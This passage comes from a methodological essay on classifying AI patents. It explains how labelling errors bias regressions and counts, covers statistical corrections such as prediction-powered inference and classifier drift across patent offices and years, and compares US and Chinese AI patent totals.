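Overlap also complicates comparisons between subfields, because the subfield counts add up to more than the number of patents. Researchers can correct the total by dividing each patent equally among its subfields, but an error in one subfield then affects the others. For example, a speech patent that also gets a false planning label counts as only half a speech patent.

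### One threshold or one per subfield

A separate threshold for each subfield seems sensible because the same score can mean different things in different subfields. The subfield classifiers also appear to overcount by different amounts. The second column below applies the count identity to the average precision and recall in Pairolero and colleagues' trial runs. The last two columns show the AIPD 2023 errors that their manual review found among documents on which the two versions disagreed.

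| Subfield | Overcount implied by trial runs | Wrongly included in review | Missed in review |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Natural language processing | 7% | 11 | 1 |
| AI hardware | 9% | 13 | 7 |
| Machine learning | 13% | 0 | 9 |
| Speech | 18% | 7 | 0 |
| Computer vision | 22% | 6 | 2 |
| Planning and control | 28% | 3 | 10 |
| Knowledge processing | 48% | 2 | 12 |

The two sources of evidence conflict. In the trial runs, knowledge processing had the largest overcount of these seven subfields, which is a reason to raise its threshold. In the manual review, its classifier missed six times as many documents as it wrongly included, which is a reason to lower it. Neither source is a random sample of patents, since the trial runs used the training mixture and the review left out every error that both versions share. Setting thresholds from either could easily move some of them in the wrong direction.

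Separate thresholds for each subfield also give researchers more freedom to reach the result they want, even unintentionally. They are also hard to set for rare subfields. If 0.6% of patents involve speech, a random sample of 1,000 contains about six speech patents, so a useful sample has to include extra patents with high speech scores.

For now, a single threshold for all subfields is the better default. Separate thresholds make sense once readers have labelled a suitable sample for each subfield, provided the researcher sets the thresholds before looking at the economic results. They would help little with AI hardware, where the labels themselves are doubtful.

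### What errors do to a regression

A regression estimates how an outcome, such as a patent's market value, differs between groups. In the simplest case, the classifier's errors have nothing to do with the outcome once the patent's true status is known. The errors then shrink the estimated effect by a known factor:

estimated effect = true effect × (precision − share of AI among patents labelled not AI)

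Suppose AI patents are worth $13 million on average and other patents $10 million, so the true difference is $3 million. In the 368-document test, 40.5% of the documents labelled AI were actually AI, and so were 7.6% (25 of 331) of those labelled not AI. At those rates, patents labelled AI would be worth an average of 10 + 3 × 0.405, or $11.2 million, and the others 10 + 3 × 0.076, or $10.2 million. The estimated difference would be about $1 million, a third of the true one, because 0.405 − 0.076 is about 0.33.

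For a rare subfield, the second term is close to zero, so the factor nearly equals precision. The FGYZ classifier's factor is 0.95 on its own test set. In a subfield that makes up 2% of patents, the same error rates would give a factor of 0.72.

Even a small bias can make the usual confidence intervals unreliable. Battaglia, Christensen and colleagues (2024), in *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning*, simulated 25,000 observations with a true effect of 2 and a classifier that was wrong only 1.2% of the time. The formula above gives an average estimate of about 1.95. But the 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true effect in 95% of simulations, contained it in only about 5%. Their width was about right, but the bias shifted their centre away from the true effect.

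More data makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the same wrong number. Battaglia and colleagues suggest that researchers report the false positive share (false positives divided by all observations) multiplied by the square root of the sample size. A higher result means that misclassification matters more relative to sampling error. In their simulation, the result was about 0.9. For the 7.7 million US patents that Fang and colleagues classified, it would be 2.8 even if only one patent in a thousand were a false positive.

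The label can also be the outcome, as in a study of whether a subsidy leads firms to file more AI patents. Meyer and Mittag, in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, cite an earlier result that the estimated effect shrinks in proportion to the sum of the two error probabilities if the errors are unrelated to the other variables. The original AIPD missed 62.5% of AI documents in the test and wrongly accepted 6.7% of the others, so the estimated effect would be 1 − 0.625 − 0.067, or 0.31, times the true effect. If a subsidy raised the share of AI patents by six percentage points, the measured rise would be less than two.

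### When errors do more than shrink an effect

Fang and colleagues warn that errors in the AIPD weaken the effects found in research on firms. Errors can also exaggerate an effect or create one that doesn't exist, so researchers can't assume that a positive finding understates the true effect.

A regression can show an AI premium even if AI adds nothing to a patent's value. This happens when software patents are worth more than other patents and the classifier often mistakes ordinary software for AI, because the patents labelled AI are then worth more on average. Comparing patents only within the same industry would reduce this problem, but it could also increase the shrinkage, because precision is lower in industries where AI is rare.

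Missed patents can also bias estimates, even when precision is 100%. Suppose half of all AI patents are in software, where AI adds $4 million to a patent's value, and half are in farming, where it adds $1 million. The true average premium is $2.5 million. If a classifier finds 80% of the software patents and 20% of the farming ones, with no false positives, the average premium among the patents it finds is $3.4 million, more than a third too high.

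*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) found that a language model applied to LinkedIn data tended to miss better-paid members of the group under study, and that these misses accounted for the whole bias. The paper recommends checking recall within each group and examining which cases the model misses, because precision does not reveal this problem. In patent data, the groups could be industries, firm sizes or periods.

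Changes in the estimated premium over time can be especially misleading. With the original AIPD's error rates from the test, the shrinkage factor is about 0.09 when AI makes up 2% of patents and 0.44 when it makes up 20%. If the true premium stayed the same while AI's share rose from 2% to 20%, the estimated premium would grow almost fivefold. An economist might conclude that investors had come to value AI more highly, when the increase came only from the classifier's higher precision.

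Counts by firm are also distorted, because false positives accumulate with the number of patents a firm owns. At the same error rates, a company with 10,000 patents and no AI would appear to have about 670 AI patents, while a start-up with 20 patents, all AI, would appear to have seven or eight. A regression on AI counts would therefore partly measure company size.

### Correcting with a small hand-labelled sample

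*Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) argues that publishing an F1 score does little to protect a study from these biases. It also finds in simulations that even a biased and fairly inaccurate classifier can be useful when researchers combine it with suitable hand-labelled data and a statistical correction.

The simplest correction is to divide the estimated effect by the shrinkage factor. The 368-document test is too small for this because the precision estimated from it is so uncertain that the correction might multiply an effect by two or by five.

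Battaglia and colleagues instead calculate the bias from the false positive share and subtract it from the estimate. In their simulation, they estimated that share from 1,000 hand-labelled observations, and the corrected confidence intervals contained the true effect close to 95% of the time. An older method, which uses the labelled sample to predict the true label from the classifier's label, gave intervals that were too narrow because the labelled sample was small relative to the full data.

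Christensen, Gonçalves and Perron (2026), in *Bootstrapping with AI/ML-generated labels*, obtain a similar correction by simulation. They repeatedly generate artificial data in which the true and predicted labels are both known and differ at the measured error rates. They then use the regression's error on the artificial data to estimate its likely error on the real data.

They applied it to 16,315 job advertisements for hotels and restaurants in San Diego, of which a language model had labelled 2.4% as offering remote work. An earlier check had found that 0.9% of all advertisements were false positives, which means that more than a third of the remote-work labels were wrong. The correction raised the estimated link between remote work and log wages from 0.65 to 0.90, or from 91% higher wages to 146% higher. The corrected estimate lies above the original confidence interval, which ended at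 0.70.

Even 0.90 may be too low, since dividing the uncorrected coefficient by the shrinkage factor (about 0.62 here) gives 1.05. The corrections of Battaglia and colleagues and of Christensen and colleagues rely on an approximation that works best when few of the positive labels are false, which may not hold for a rare AI subfield. They also assume that the errors are essentially unrelated to the outcome.

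Prediction-powered inference avoids that assumption. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine many predictions with a small hand-labelled sample to get valid confidence intervals, however bad the classifier is. For an average or a share, *PERRY* (2025) gives a formula that amounts to this:

corrected share = share labelled AI in the whole collection + average of (reader's label − classifier's label) in the sample

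Each label is 1 for AI and 0 for not AI. Suppose a classifier labels 150,000 of a million patents as AI, or 15%. Readers then label a random sample of 1,000, with these invented results:

| | Readers: AI | Readers: not AI | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier: AI | 92 | 60 | 152 |
| Classifier: not AI | 18 | 830 | 848 |
| Total | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

In the sample of 1,000 patents, the classifier labelled 152 as AI and the readers labelled 110, so the classifier overcounted by 4.2 percentage points. Subtracting this from the classifier's 15% gives a corrected share of 10.8%, or about 108,000 patents, with a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 1.7 points. The readers' labels alone give 11.0%, plus or minus 1.9 points, so using the classifier makes the estimate only slightly more precise.

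With a worse classifier, the method can do harm. *PPI++* (2023) points out that when the predictions are inaccurate, the intervals can be wider than those from the hand labels alone. The original AIPD is an example: with the error rates from the 368-document test, the interval would be about 15% wider. *PPI++* solves this by giving the predictions a weight, λ, that depends on how good they are:

corrected share = λ × share labelled AI in the whole collection + average of (reader's label − λ × classifier's label) in the sample

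With λ = 0, the formula uses only the readers' labels, and with λ = 1 it is the original method. When the collection is much larger than the sample, the best λ for estimating a share equals the factor by which classification error shrinks a regression coefficient. In the invented sample, this is 92/152 − 18/848, or 0.58, and the estimate becomes 10.9%, plus or minus 1.4 points. Without the classifier, readers would need to label about 1,800 patents to get an equally precise estimate. For the original AIPD, the best λ is 0.33, and using the classifier would improve precision only as much as labelling about 11% more patents by hand.

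The same idea works for a regression. Suppose the classifier's labels give an AI premium of $1.0 million in the whole collection. In the hand-labelled sample, the premium is $2.8 million with the readers' labels and $0.9 million with the classifier's. Adding the $1.9 million difference to the $1.0 million gives a corrected estimate of $2.9 million. The correction remains valid when errors are related to patent value, because the comparison includes the value of every misclassified patent in the sample.

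Patents suit this method well. Christensen and colleagues note that economists often have no hand-labelled data that also include the outcome, but a patent researcher can label a sample from the collection under study, where each patent already has a date, owner and citations. The main difficulty is sample size, because patent values vary so much that a sample of 1,000 patents may give only a rough correction.

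The readers must label documents that the classifier was not trained on. A team that trains its own classifier can use the same labels both to train it and to correct for its errors through cross-prediction, which Zrnic and Candès introduced in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The team divides the labelled documents into parts and classifies each part with a model trained on the others. Zrnic and Candès found that this consistently gave more precise results than reserving some of the labels for training.

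All these corrections assume that the readers' labels are correct. If stricter readers had found 80 AI patents in the invented sample instead of 110, the estimated share would have been about three percentage points lower, a difference roughly twice the stated margin of error. A careful study would therefore report the corrected result under both the strict and the generous labelling standards described earlier.

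## Applying a classifier to other patent offices and later years

Error rates measured on one set of patents hold only for similar patents. The FGYZ classifier was trained on US examples, most of them published before 2019, but Fang and colleagues also used it on Chinese patents and on patents granted as late as 2023. The formulas in the previous section can adjust for a change in the share of AI patents, but not for a change in the error rates.

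### What differs at another patent office

Suppose a Chinese company patents the apple grader. The classifier works on English text, so the patent must be translated, and the translation may not use the same words as US applicants. For example, machine translations of Chinese patents have often rendered the term for deep learning as "depth learning". A language model may infer the meaning from the surrounding words, but it had little chance to learn the phrase from US patents.

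Drafting customs also differ between patent offices. Many Chinese abstracts open by naming the invention's technical field. If the apple grader's abstract began by placing it in "the technical field of artificial intelligence", the classifier might label the patent as AI regardless of what its claims covered.

Some worldwide databases, such as the European Patent Office's statistical database PATSTAT, provide titles and abstracts but no claims. Pairolero and colleagues suggest testing a classifier that uses only titles and abstracts, since it could cover patents worldwide. But the AIPD counts an invention as AI if either the abstract or the claims describe AI, so dropping the claims narrows the definition as well as giving the classifier less text.

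Citations are also hard to compare across patent offices. US applicants must disclose earlier work they know to be relevant, while many other offices leave most of the citing to examiners. A classifier that uses citations as an input, as the original AIPD's did, could make different errors abroad for this reason alone.

Patent types with similar names can also differ between countries. A US "utility patent" corresponds to a Chinese "invention patent", while a Chinese "utility model" is a lesser right that the office grants without a full examination. Fang and colleagues included only invention patents.

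### The transfer to Chinese patents

Fang and colleagues applied the US-trained classifier to 5.4 million Chinese patents granted between 2010 and 2023, using the English abstracts and claims in the patent records. They then checked the labels indirectly, using citation links and shared vocabulary, as they had for US patents.

The citation check used only citations from Chinese patents to US patents. In every subfield, Chinese patents labelled AI had stronger links to US AI patents than other Chinese patents did, and weaker links to US non-AI patents. In natural language processing, machine learning and speech, the links to US AI patents were several times stronger. The vocabulary check also supported the classifier's labels in every subfield.

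The citation result rules out a complete failure. If translation had made the scores meaningless, both groups of Chinese patents would have cited US AI patents at about the same rate. But a mediocre classifier could also produce a large gap between the groups, so a large gap is weak evidence of high precision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that true Chinese AI patents cite US AI patents at 4 times the random rate and other Chinese patents cite them at 0.6 times. If 95% of the AI labels are right, the patents labelled AI will cite US AI patents at about 3.8 times the random rate. If only half are right, they will still cite them at 2.3 times. In either case, the rate for patents labelled not AI would be about 0.7 times, assuming that 3% of them are really AI.

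The vocabulary check is even weaker, as it was for US patents. If the classifier labels ordinary data processing as AI in both countries, the mislabelled patents will use similar words and may well cite each other too.

The citation evidence also covers only Chinese patents that cite US ones, and many of these probably belong to multinational companies. Microsoft, IBM and Google are among the ten largest owners of Chinese patents on language processing in the FGYZ data. Their Chinese patents may often be translations of US filings, which should be the easiest for a US-trained classifier to label correctly. The check leaves out small Chinese firms whose patents cite only Chinese documents.

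Fang and colleagues report both checks only for the period as a whole. The classifier labelled 3% of Chinese patents as AI in 2014 and about 20% in 2023. The 2014 figure means that the classifier wrongly accepted at most about 3% of non-AI patents that year. But it could have missed many AI patents in 2014 and fewer later, in which case the growth would be partly an artefact.

A hand-labelled sample of Chinese patents would answer most of these questions, but the April 2026 version of the paper has none, so it gives no precision or recall for China. Measuring precision would take little time, since two people working at the pace of Erana and Finlayson's students could each read 400 patents labelled AI in about 17 hours. Ideally, one would read the Chinese originals and the other the English translations, and the same person would read some patents in both languages, to separate translation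 errors from classification errors.

Another test, which needs no human readers, uses inventions that have both a US and a Chinese patent. A researcher could run the classifier on both texts and count how often the labels differ. Because the invention is the same, most differences would come from translation or drafting, although the two offices sometimes allow different claims. The result would apply mainly to companies that file abroad.

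### Datasets built for worldwide use

DeepInnovationAI, a dataset of AI papers and patents, covers far more countries. In *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation from Academic Research to Industrial Patents*, Gong, Zou and colleagues (2025) used only titles and abstracts to identify 2,356,204 AI patents from 1960 to 2020 among nearly 100 million patent records.

They built the classifier in stages:

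1. A search by keywords and IPC codes sorted the records into likely AI and likely non-AI.
2. GPT-4 read a subset and answered "yes" or "no" to whether each patent was related to AI.
3. About 60,000 of the resulting labels trained a first BERT classifier, which was good at rejecting patents that clearly weren't AI.
4. Comparing the search, GPT-4 and the first classifier produced a million training, validation and test examples, half of them AI.
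5. A second BERT classifier learned from 800,000 of these and made the final decisions.

On 100,000 examples held back from the million, the final classifier had a precision of 96.3% and a recall of 97.4%. Gong and colleagues also had experts label 6,000 other patents by hand, which allows a comparison of the stages:

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keywords and IPC codes | 80.1% | 90.5% |
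| First BERT classifier | 77.4% | 87.4% |
| GPT-4 | 95.1% | 91.9% |
| Final BERT classifier | 80.7% | 99.2% |

The final classifier's precision was about 16 percentage points lower when tested against expert labels than against labels from the pipeline that had produced its training data. It was hardly more precise than the keyword search, though it missed far fewer AI patents. GPT-4 was much more precise than the classifier it had helped to train, but Gong and colleagues considered it too expensive to run on the whole collection.

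Even the 80.7% may not apply to the released dataset. About 40% of the 6,000 patents were AI patents, and the classifier wrongly accepted 16% of the rest. At that rate, it would have wrongly accepted roughly 16 million of 100 million patents, yet the dataset contains only 2.4 million. Either the 6,000 included unusually many difficult cases, or the classifier ran on a much smaller pool. Precision in the released dataset could be higher or lower than in the test.

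Gong and colleagues warn of a bias towards English-language documents. Their final classifier also started from a version of BERT trained on English text, so it depends on translations as much as FGYZ does.

*Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of Europe's position in AI, takes a simpler approach. It uses a dataset of patents granted from 2010 to 2023, which Stanford University's AI Index team built from PATSTAT using keywords and classification codes. The study links these patents to a commercial database of companies, which lacks applicant information for about 17% of the patents. If these gaps are more common in some countries than in others, comparisons of firms will be biased even where the AI labels are correct.

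| Dataset | Text used | Method | Test against human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues, Chinese patents | Translated abstracts and claims | Fine-tuned PatentSBERTa | None |
| Gong and colleagues | Titles and abstracts | BERT trained with GPT-4's help | 6,000 patents |
| *Owning the Intelligence* | PATSTAT text | Keywords and codes | No precision or recall in its data section |

For a worldwide count, DeepInnovationAI has the best published test of the three, but its data stop in 2020. The Stanford data are more recent and easier to inspect. Neither dataset comes with error rates for individual countries, which an international comparison needs most. An overall precision of 80%, for example, could combine 90% for US patents with 65% for Chinese ones.

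### Which years the AIPD covers

The AIPD also has a gap in recent years. In July 2026, the USPTO's catalogue entry, *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers*, still listed 2023 as the last year of coverage. The entry's document count is still that of the first release. The USPTO has extended its general patent data through December 31, 2025, so two years of US patents have no AIPD labels. Labeling them requires running a classifier on documents newer than any it was trained on.

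### When classification codes change

Code searches go out of date fairly visibly. In January 2022, for example, a new subclass for image and video recognition, G06V, replaced much of group G06K 9. A search for G06K 9 alone would show a sharp drop in computer vision patents that year, even though inventors' work had not changed.

The effect of a change in the classification scheme depends on which codes a database stores. Some databases keep the codes a patent had on publication, while others update them when the scheme changes. In the first kind, an old query works for old patents but fails for new ones, and in the second it may fail for both. Pairolero and colleagues, who had to rewrite their seed queries because of such changes, advise checking which codes a database stores. They kept the same approach in the new queries but found it difficult to match the scope of the old ones exactly.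 Some of the difference between older and newer seeds may therefore come from the queries rather than the technology.

The USPTO's *Compilation of Changes to the CPC Scheme* lists new, revised and deleted codes and marks the projects for which the offices have finished moving older patents to the new codes. Until that move is finished, a careful search should include both old and new codes and count each patent once.

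### When vocabulary changes

A trained classifier's failures are less visible because it scores every document, even one unlike its training data. New terms and old terms with new meanings can both cause errors. In a patent from 2005, "prompt" usually means a message asking the user to do something, but in a patent on a language model it means the model's input. Similarly, "token" might mean a security device in the older patent, but it means a piece of text in the one on a language model.

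In a newer version of the apple grader, the processor might send each photograph to a general-purpose AI model with the prompt "Grade this apple from 1 to 5". The abstract might not mention training data, weights or a neural network, because another company trained the model. A classifier trained on older patents could label this as ordinary data processing. It would probably be more accurate on a patent for training a language model, since much of the vocabulary of training is older. The classifier may therefore be most likely to miss patents that use AI without improving it, which are also the patents that show how far AI has spread.

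The few recent seeds in the AIPD 2023's training data offer only limited protection. Pairolero and colleagues' two manual reviews don't test the newest labels, because both relied on comparisons with the original AIPD and so could not include anything published after 2020. The AIPD 2023 shows annual machine learning applications rising from nearly 12,000 in 2018 to almost 29,000 in 2023. Much of that increase is surely real, but nobody has published a labelled sample that shows how much.

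### How WIPO finds generative AI patents

Generative AI has changed so quickly that even a specialised search can become outdated within a few years. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) counts 18,862 new patent families in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. In 2025, about 14,100 families involved large language models and 5,200 involved generative adversarial networks, an older method that trains one network to create images and another to distinguish them from real ones. Generative adversarial networks had previously been the most common type in WIPO's data, so a classifier trained on generative AI patents from that period would have had relatively few examples involving language models.

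The update uses the same analytical framework as WIPO's 2024 *Patent Landscape Report on Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The analytics company EconSight worked on both and, according to Unified Patents, another patent analytics company, used a two-stage process. The first stage aimed for high recall by searching for general terms such as "generative AI" and for specific techniques such as generative adversarial networks. The 2024 report has separate appendices for patent searches and prompts, so a generative model apparently helped sort the results.

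Unified Patents trained its own classifier on a refined version of EconSight's examples, so agreement between its counts and WIPO's would be only weak evidence that both are right. The CPC now has a code for generative networks, G06N 3/0475, which allows a more independent comparison, but a patent that merely uses a language model may not receive it.

Generative AI patents would test a US-trained classifier on both foreign filings and new vocabulary. Inventors in China account for about three quarters of the generative AI patent families published in 2024 and 2025, and only about 9% of the 2025 families appeared in more than one jurisdiction. The classifier would mostly have to work from translations, with no US version for comparison.

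### How to check for drift

Drift is a change in a classifier's error rates as the documents change. The most reliable way to check for it is to label a new sample of patents from each year, drawn from both those the classifier accepted and those it rejected. Labellers should get the years in mixed order, along with some patents labelled in earlier rounds. Otherwise, a labeller who becomes stricter over time could make the classifier seem to get worse.

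Samples need to be fairly large to detect a change in precision. With 200 accepted patents per year, a precision near 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so only a fall of roughly ten points or more between two years would be detectable. One applicant can also distort a sample. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, owns nearly 3,000 generative AI patent families, almost all published in 2025, about 8% of that year's total. If many of them share the same wording, the classifier may get nearly all of them right or nearly all wrong, so researchers should also report results without the largest applicants.

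Comparing scores by year and subfield takes less work, and the AIPD's raw scores make it possible without new labels. But a rise in the average machine learning score could reflect either more machine learning or more false positives. Comparing patents of the same type helps distinguish the two. If, for example, the speech classifier accepts 92% of patents with a speech recognition code in 2015 but only 75% in 2023, either the classifier has become worse at recognising speech patents or examiners are using the code differently. Reading a hundred of the rejected patents should show which.

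A researcher could test recall on language models by counting how many patents with "large language model" in their claims the classifier rejects. A high number would show that recall has fallen. A low number would be less informative, because patents that use the term are easy to classify. Stable confidence scores don't rule out drift, since these classifiers can misclassify patents with high confidence.

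If the checks find drift, the new labels can correct that year's count or help to retrain the classifier. Retraining also changes the classifier's labels for earlier years. Of the documents labeled as AI in at least one version of the AIPD, 55% have that label in only one version. A researcher who retrains should therefore rescore the whole series, because joining the retrained classifier's labels to the old ones could create a jump in the count that doesn't reflect a change in invention.

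## How the choice of method changes economic findings

Hötte and colleagues applied four of the methods from earlier sections to the US patents granted between 1990 and 2019. The keyword search found 54,145 AI patents, WIPO's query 158,652, the search for citations to AI research 178,004, and the original AIPD classifier 595,047. For 2019, AI's share of US patents ranged from 3% to 17%, depending on the method.

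### Why the four lists overlap so little

Between them, the four methods labelled about 732,000 patents as AI, but all four agreed on only 10,062 of these, or 1.37%. Agreement was low partly because the keyword search, which produced the shortest list, found only 54,145 patents. Even if the other three methods had accepted all of those, agreement would have reached only 7.4%.

Dividing by the shortest list is more informative. Of the 54,145 keyword patents, 19% also appear in all three other lists. This overlap is low, but far greater than chance would produce. Four random lists of the same lengths, drawn from the five to six million patents the USPTO granted in those years, would typically share fewer than ten patents.

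Hötte and colleagues also compared the lists in pairs, using the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of patents in both lists divided by the number in either. The similarity was no higher than about 20% for any pair. For some pairs, this is because the lists differ greatly in length. The AIPD list is 11 times as long as the keyword list, so their similarity can't exceed 9%. But the WIPO and citation lists are nearly the same length, and their similarity could have reached 89%. Even at 20%, they would share only about 56,000 patents, a third of each list, so these two methods identify largely different inventions.

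Much of the disagreement concerns patents that only the AIPD classifies as AI. The other three lists together contain at most 390,801 different patents, so at least 341,000 have only the AIPD's label. The overlap alone can't show which list is more accurate. The examiners' test from earlier sections gives reasons to doubt both sides, since the original AIPD had a precision of 41% and WIPO's query had a recall of 10%.

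### Findings that depend on the method

These are some of the results that Hötte and colleagues obtained from each list:

| | Keywords | Citations to AI research | WIPO | Original AIPD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Growth, 2000–2009 | 39% | 132% | 121% | 116% |
| Growth, 2010–2019 | 377% | 91% | 302% | 107% |
| Generality index | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| CPC subclasses per patent | 1.92 | 1.97 | 2.05 | 1.64 |
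| Share with public research support, 2010–2017 | 33% | 52% | 28% | 22% |
| Share held by the four largest firms | 11.7% | 17.4% | 16.2% | 17.7% |

The methods differ most in the growth rates they produce. AI patenting accelerated sharply in the 2010s when measured by keywords or WIPO's query, but grew a little more slowly than in the previous decade when measured by the other two methods.

Labelling errors could bias these results in opposite directions. A classifier with a steady false positive rate understates growth, as the section on thresholds showed. A keyword search can overstate growth if applicants start using fashionable terms for work they were already doing. The true rate may well lie between the two, but an economist who used only one list would see no sign of these errors.

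The choice of method can also change estimates of how much public research funding contributes to AI patents. Such funding supported about half of the recent AI patents in the citation list but less than a quarter of those in the AIPD list. Patents that cite research papers are more likely to come from universities, which get much of the public money, so the citation method partly selects for publicly funded patents.

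Hötte and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI is a general-purpose technology. Such a technology, like electricity, improves quickly, spreads across the economy and prompts inventions in other fields. One of their measures is a generality index, based on where the citations to AI patents come from:

generality = 1 − Σⱼ sⱼ²

Here sⱼ is the share of citations that come from CPC section j, excluding citations within the same section. If the citations came equally from four sections, the index would be 1 − 4 × (1/4)², or 0.75. The keyword list's index of 0.81 corresponds to an even spread over about 5.3 sections, and the AIPD's 0.73 to an even spread over about 3.7.

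The AIPD list ranks last on this index, although the method is meant to find AI wherever it occurs. False positives may be one reason. If many of the list's patents cover ordinary data processing, most citations to them will come from other computing patents. But the list also covers the most technology classes in total, between 70% and 90%, because it is so long. It can therefore look like the most general list or the least, depending on whether a researcher counts all the classes it covers or averages over patents.

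All four lists fit the idea of a general-purpose technology in some respects. They grew faster than US patents as a whole, and more classes cite the average AI patent than cite the average patent. But the full set of patents scores higher on the generality index than any of the AI lists. Hötte and colleagues regard this as natural because the full set covers every field, but it means the index alone can't show that AI is unusually general.

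Hötte and colleagues suggest using keywords or WIPO's query to study AI as a general-purpose technology, because the patents these methods select show the features of such a technology most clearly. This is somewhat circular, since a researcher who picks a method for that reason has partly chosen the answer. The breadth of the keyword-selected patents may also depend heavily on the word "robot". They found that four terms ("robot", "machine learning", "neural network" and "pattern recognition") account for most of those patents.

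Lee and Jung (2026), in *Technological impact, generality, and complementarity of artificial intelligence patents*, used AIPD labels to compare Samsung Electronics' AI patents with similar non-AI patents from the same company, drawn from 86,824 patents filed between 1982 and 2018. The AI patents had more influence on later inventions, in a wider range of fields. This finding is compatible with the AIPD's last place above because Lee and Jung compared AI with non-AI patents, while the earlier ranking compared definitions of AI.

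The results by subfield are harder to interpret because the differences were largest in computer vision, speech and machine learning, where AIPD labels also seem most reliable. Random labelling errors shrink an estimated effect, so the effect could be equally large in every subfield and still look smaller where the labels are worse.

### Findings that survive

IBM, Microsoft and Google are among the five largest owners of AI patents in all four lists. These three and Canon also lead the US ranking that Fang and colleagues produced with the FGYZ classifier. Below the top few, the order depends on the method. Samsung is in the top five under three methods but missing from the citation method's top ten, where Apple appears instead. Fanuc, a maker of industrial robots, is in the top ten only under the keyword method.

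The agreement about the leaders is weaker evidence that the labels are accurate than it seems, because IBM receives so many patents of every kind that it would probably rank near the top of a random sample. A classifier's false positives would also include many IBM patents.

AI patents are only modestly concentrated among firms, although Hötte and colleagues describe them as concentrated in a few. The four largest firms hold between 12% and 18% of the AI patents owned by companies. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of all firms' squared shares, is at most 0.014, the value that about 70 firms of equal size would produce. By this measure, concentration does not rise steadily over the three decades in any of the lists.

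Fang and colleagues, by contrast, find that US AI patenting has become more concentrated since the early 1990s. The share held by the top 1% of owners peaked at just over half in the mid-2010s. Much of this conflict probably comes from how concentration is measured rather than from the AI labels. The top 1% is ten owners in a field of 1,000 but 200 in a field of 20,000, so its share can rise just because it includes more owners.

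### Counting AI patents in the United States and China

For 2023, Fang and colleagues count 48,197 AI patents among 227,499 US grants and 183,302 among 895,488 Chinese grants. AI's share of grants is 21.2% in the United States and 20.5% in China, and they describe the two countries as having converged.

The US total looks too low. The USPTO reports granting more than 300,000 utility patents in 2023, so the data may lack about a quarter of that year's grants. If the missing patents resemble the others, AI's share is unaffected, but the US count should be above 63,000. China's count would then be less than 3 times the US count, instead of 3.8 times.

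Labelling errors are unlikely to remove that lead. Even if FGYZ's precision were 16 percentage points lower against expert labels, as it was for the classifier in *A Global Dataset Mapping the AI Innovation*, about 148,000 of the Chinese patents it labels as AI would still be labelled correctly. China's true count would fall to 63,000 only if about two-thirds of those labels were wrong.

The convergence in shares is much more fragile, because it requires similar error rates in both countries. This table applies the error-rate formula from the section on thresholds to some invented rates:

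| Assumed error rates | True US share | True Chinese share |
|---|---:|---:|
| 91% recall and 3% false positives in both countries | 21% | 20% |
| The same, but 8% false positives in China | 21% | 15% |
| The same, but 70% recall in China | 21% | 26% |

Any of these rows could be close to the truth, since nobody has published error rates for the Chinese labels. Fang and colleagues argue in a June 2026 summary that classification errors in older measures can bias comparisons between countries, but errors in their own measure can do the same.

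They also find that AI patents divide among the subfields in much the same way in both countries, with planning the largest. Some of this similarity could come from using one classifier for both. If the classifier tends to misclassify business software as planning, it will do so in both countries and make their patents look more alike than they are.

Another disagreement, over which country learns more from the other, probably has little to do with AI labels. Stanford SCCEI's summary of the FGYZ research is titled *China Leads the World in AI Patents but Still Learns More from America*. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that US filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite US patents far less. The AI Index describes total citation flows, which are larger from the United States partly because US applicants must disclose related work. Fang and colleagues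 instead adjust for the number of patents available to cite and compare foreign citations with domestic ones. Their measure is better suited to judging how much one country depends on the other.

### Why the headline totals differ

Recent totals for AI patents differ in what they count as well as in how they define AI:

| Source | AI patents | Year | What it counts |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Fang and colleagues | 231,499 | 2023 | Grants by the US and Chinese offices |
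| Stanford HAI | 131,121 | 2024 | Grants worldwide |
| WIPO | 37,808 | 2025 | Patent families in generative AI only |

The AI Index total rose by 8.2% from 2023 to 2024, which implies about 121,000 AI patent grants worldwide in 2023. Fang and colleagues find almost twice as many that year at just two patent offices.

*Owning the Intelligence*, which uses the AI Index team's patent data, reports 80,371 AI patents granted to US applicants from 2010 to 2023. Fang and colleagues count 659,504 AI patents granted by the US office over the same years, about eight times as many. Both count only grants, so pending applications can't explain the difference.

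The US office also grants patents to foreign companies, and five of the ten largest owners in the FGYZ ranking are Japanese or Korean. In Hötte and colleagues' AIPD list, 72% of patents had US applicants. If the same share applies to the FGYZ patents, about 475,000 of them have US applicants. Allowing for the 17% of AI Index patents with no applicant information would raise the AI Index count from 80,371 to about 97,000. The remaining gap is almost fivefold. It must come mainly from the difference between the USPTO's broad definition of AI, which FGYZ inherits, and the AI Index team's narrower search by keywords and codes.

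The choice of method also affects how countries rank. Over those 14 years, Fang and colleagues find almost as many AI patents in China (651,629) as in the United States (659,504). In the AI Index data, Chinese applicants have 220,463, which is 2.7 times the US number. The AI Index's narrower method excludes a much larger share of the US patents, perhaps because more of them are business software that counts as AI only under a broad definition.

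For 2024, the AI Index gives China 74.2% of AI patent grants and the United States 12.1%. Its text puts the number of US grants at 15,290, but its chart shows about 15,920, which fits the 12.1% share, so the text appears to have two digits swapped.

WIPO's count of 37,808 inventions covers one branch of AI. Because it counts inventions when their applications are published instead of when patents are granted, it reflects new technology sooner than the other totals, but it also includes applications that will never be granted.

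Commercial figures add further variation. Digital Science's *IFI CLAIMS* reports more than 100,000 AI patent grants and ranks Samsung first for AI patent applications worldwide in 2025, with 2,162. It also puts agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) at 15% of AI patents, up from 7% in the previous findings. The increase may partly reflect new search terms.

### What AI patents are worth

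Fang and colleagues find that AI patents are worth more on average than other patents in both countries and in every subfield. They use Kogan and colleagues' 2017 method, which infers a patent's value from how its owner's share price moves around the grant date, after adjusting for overall market movement.

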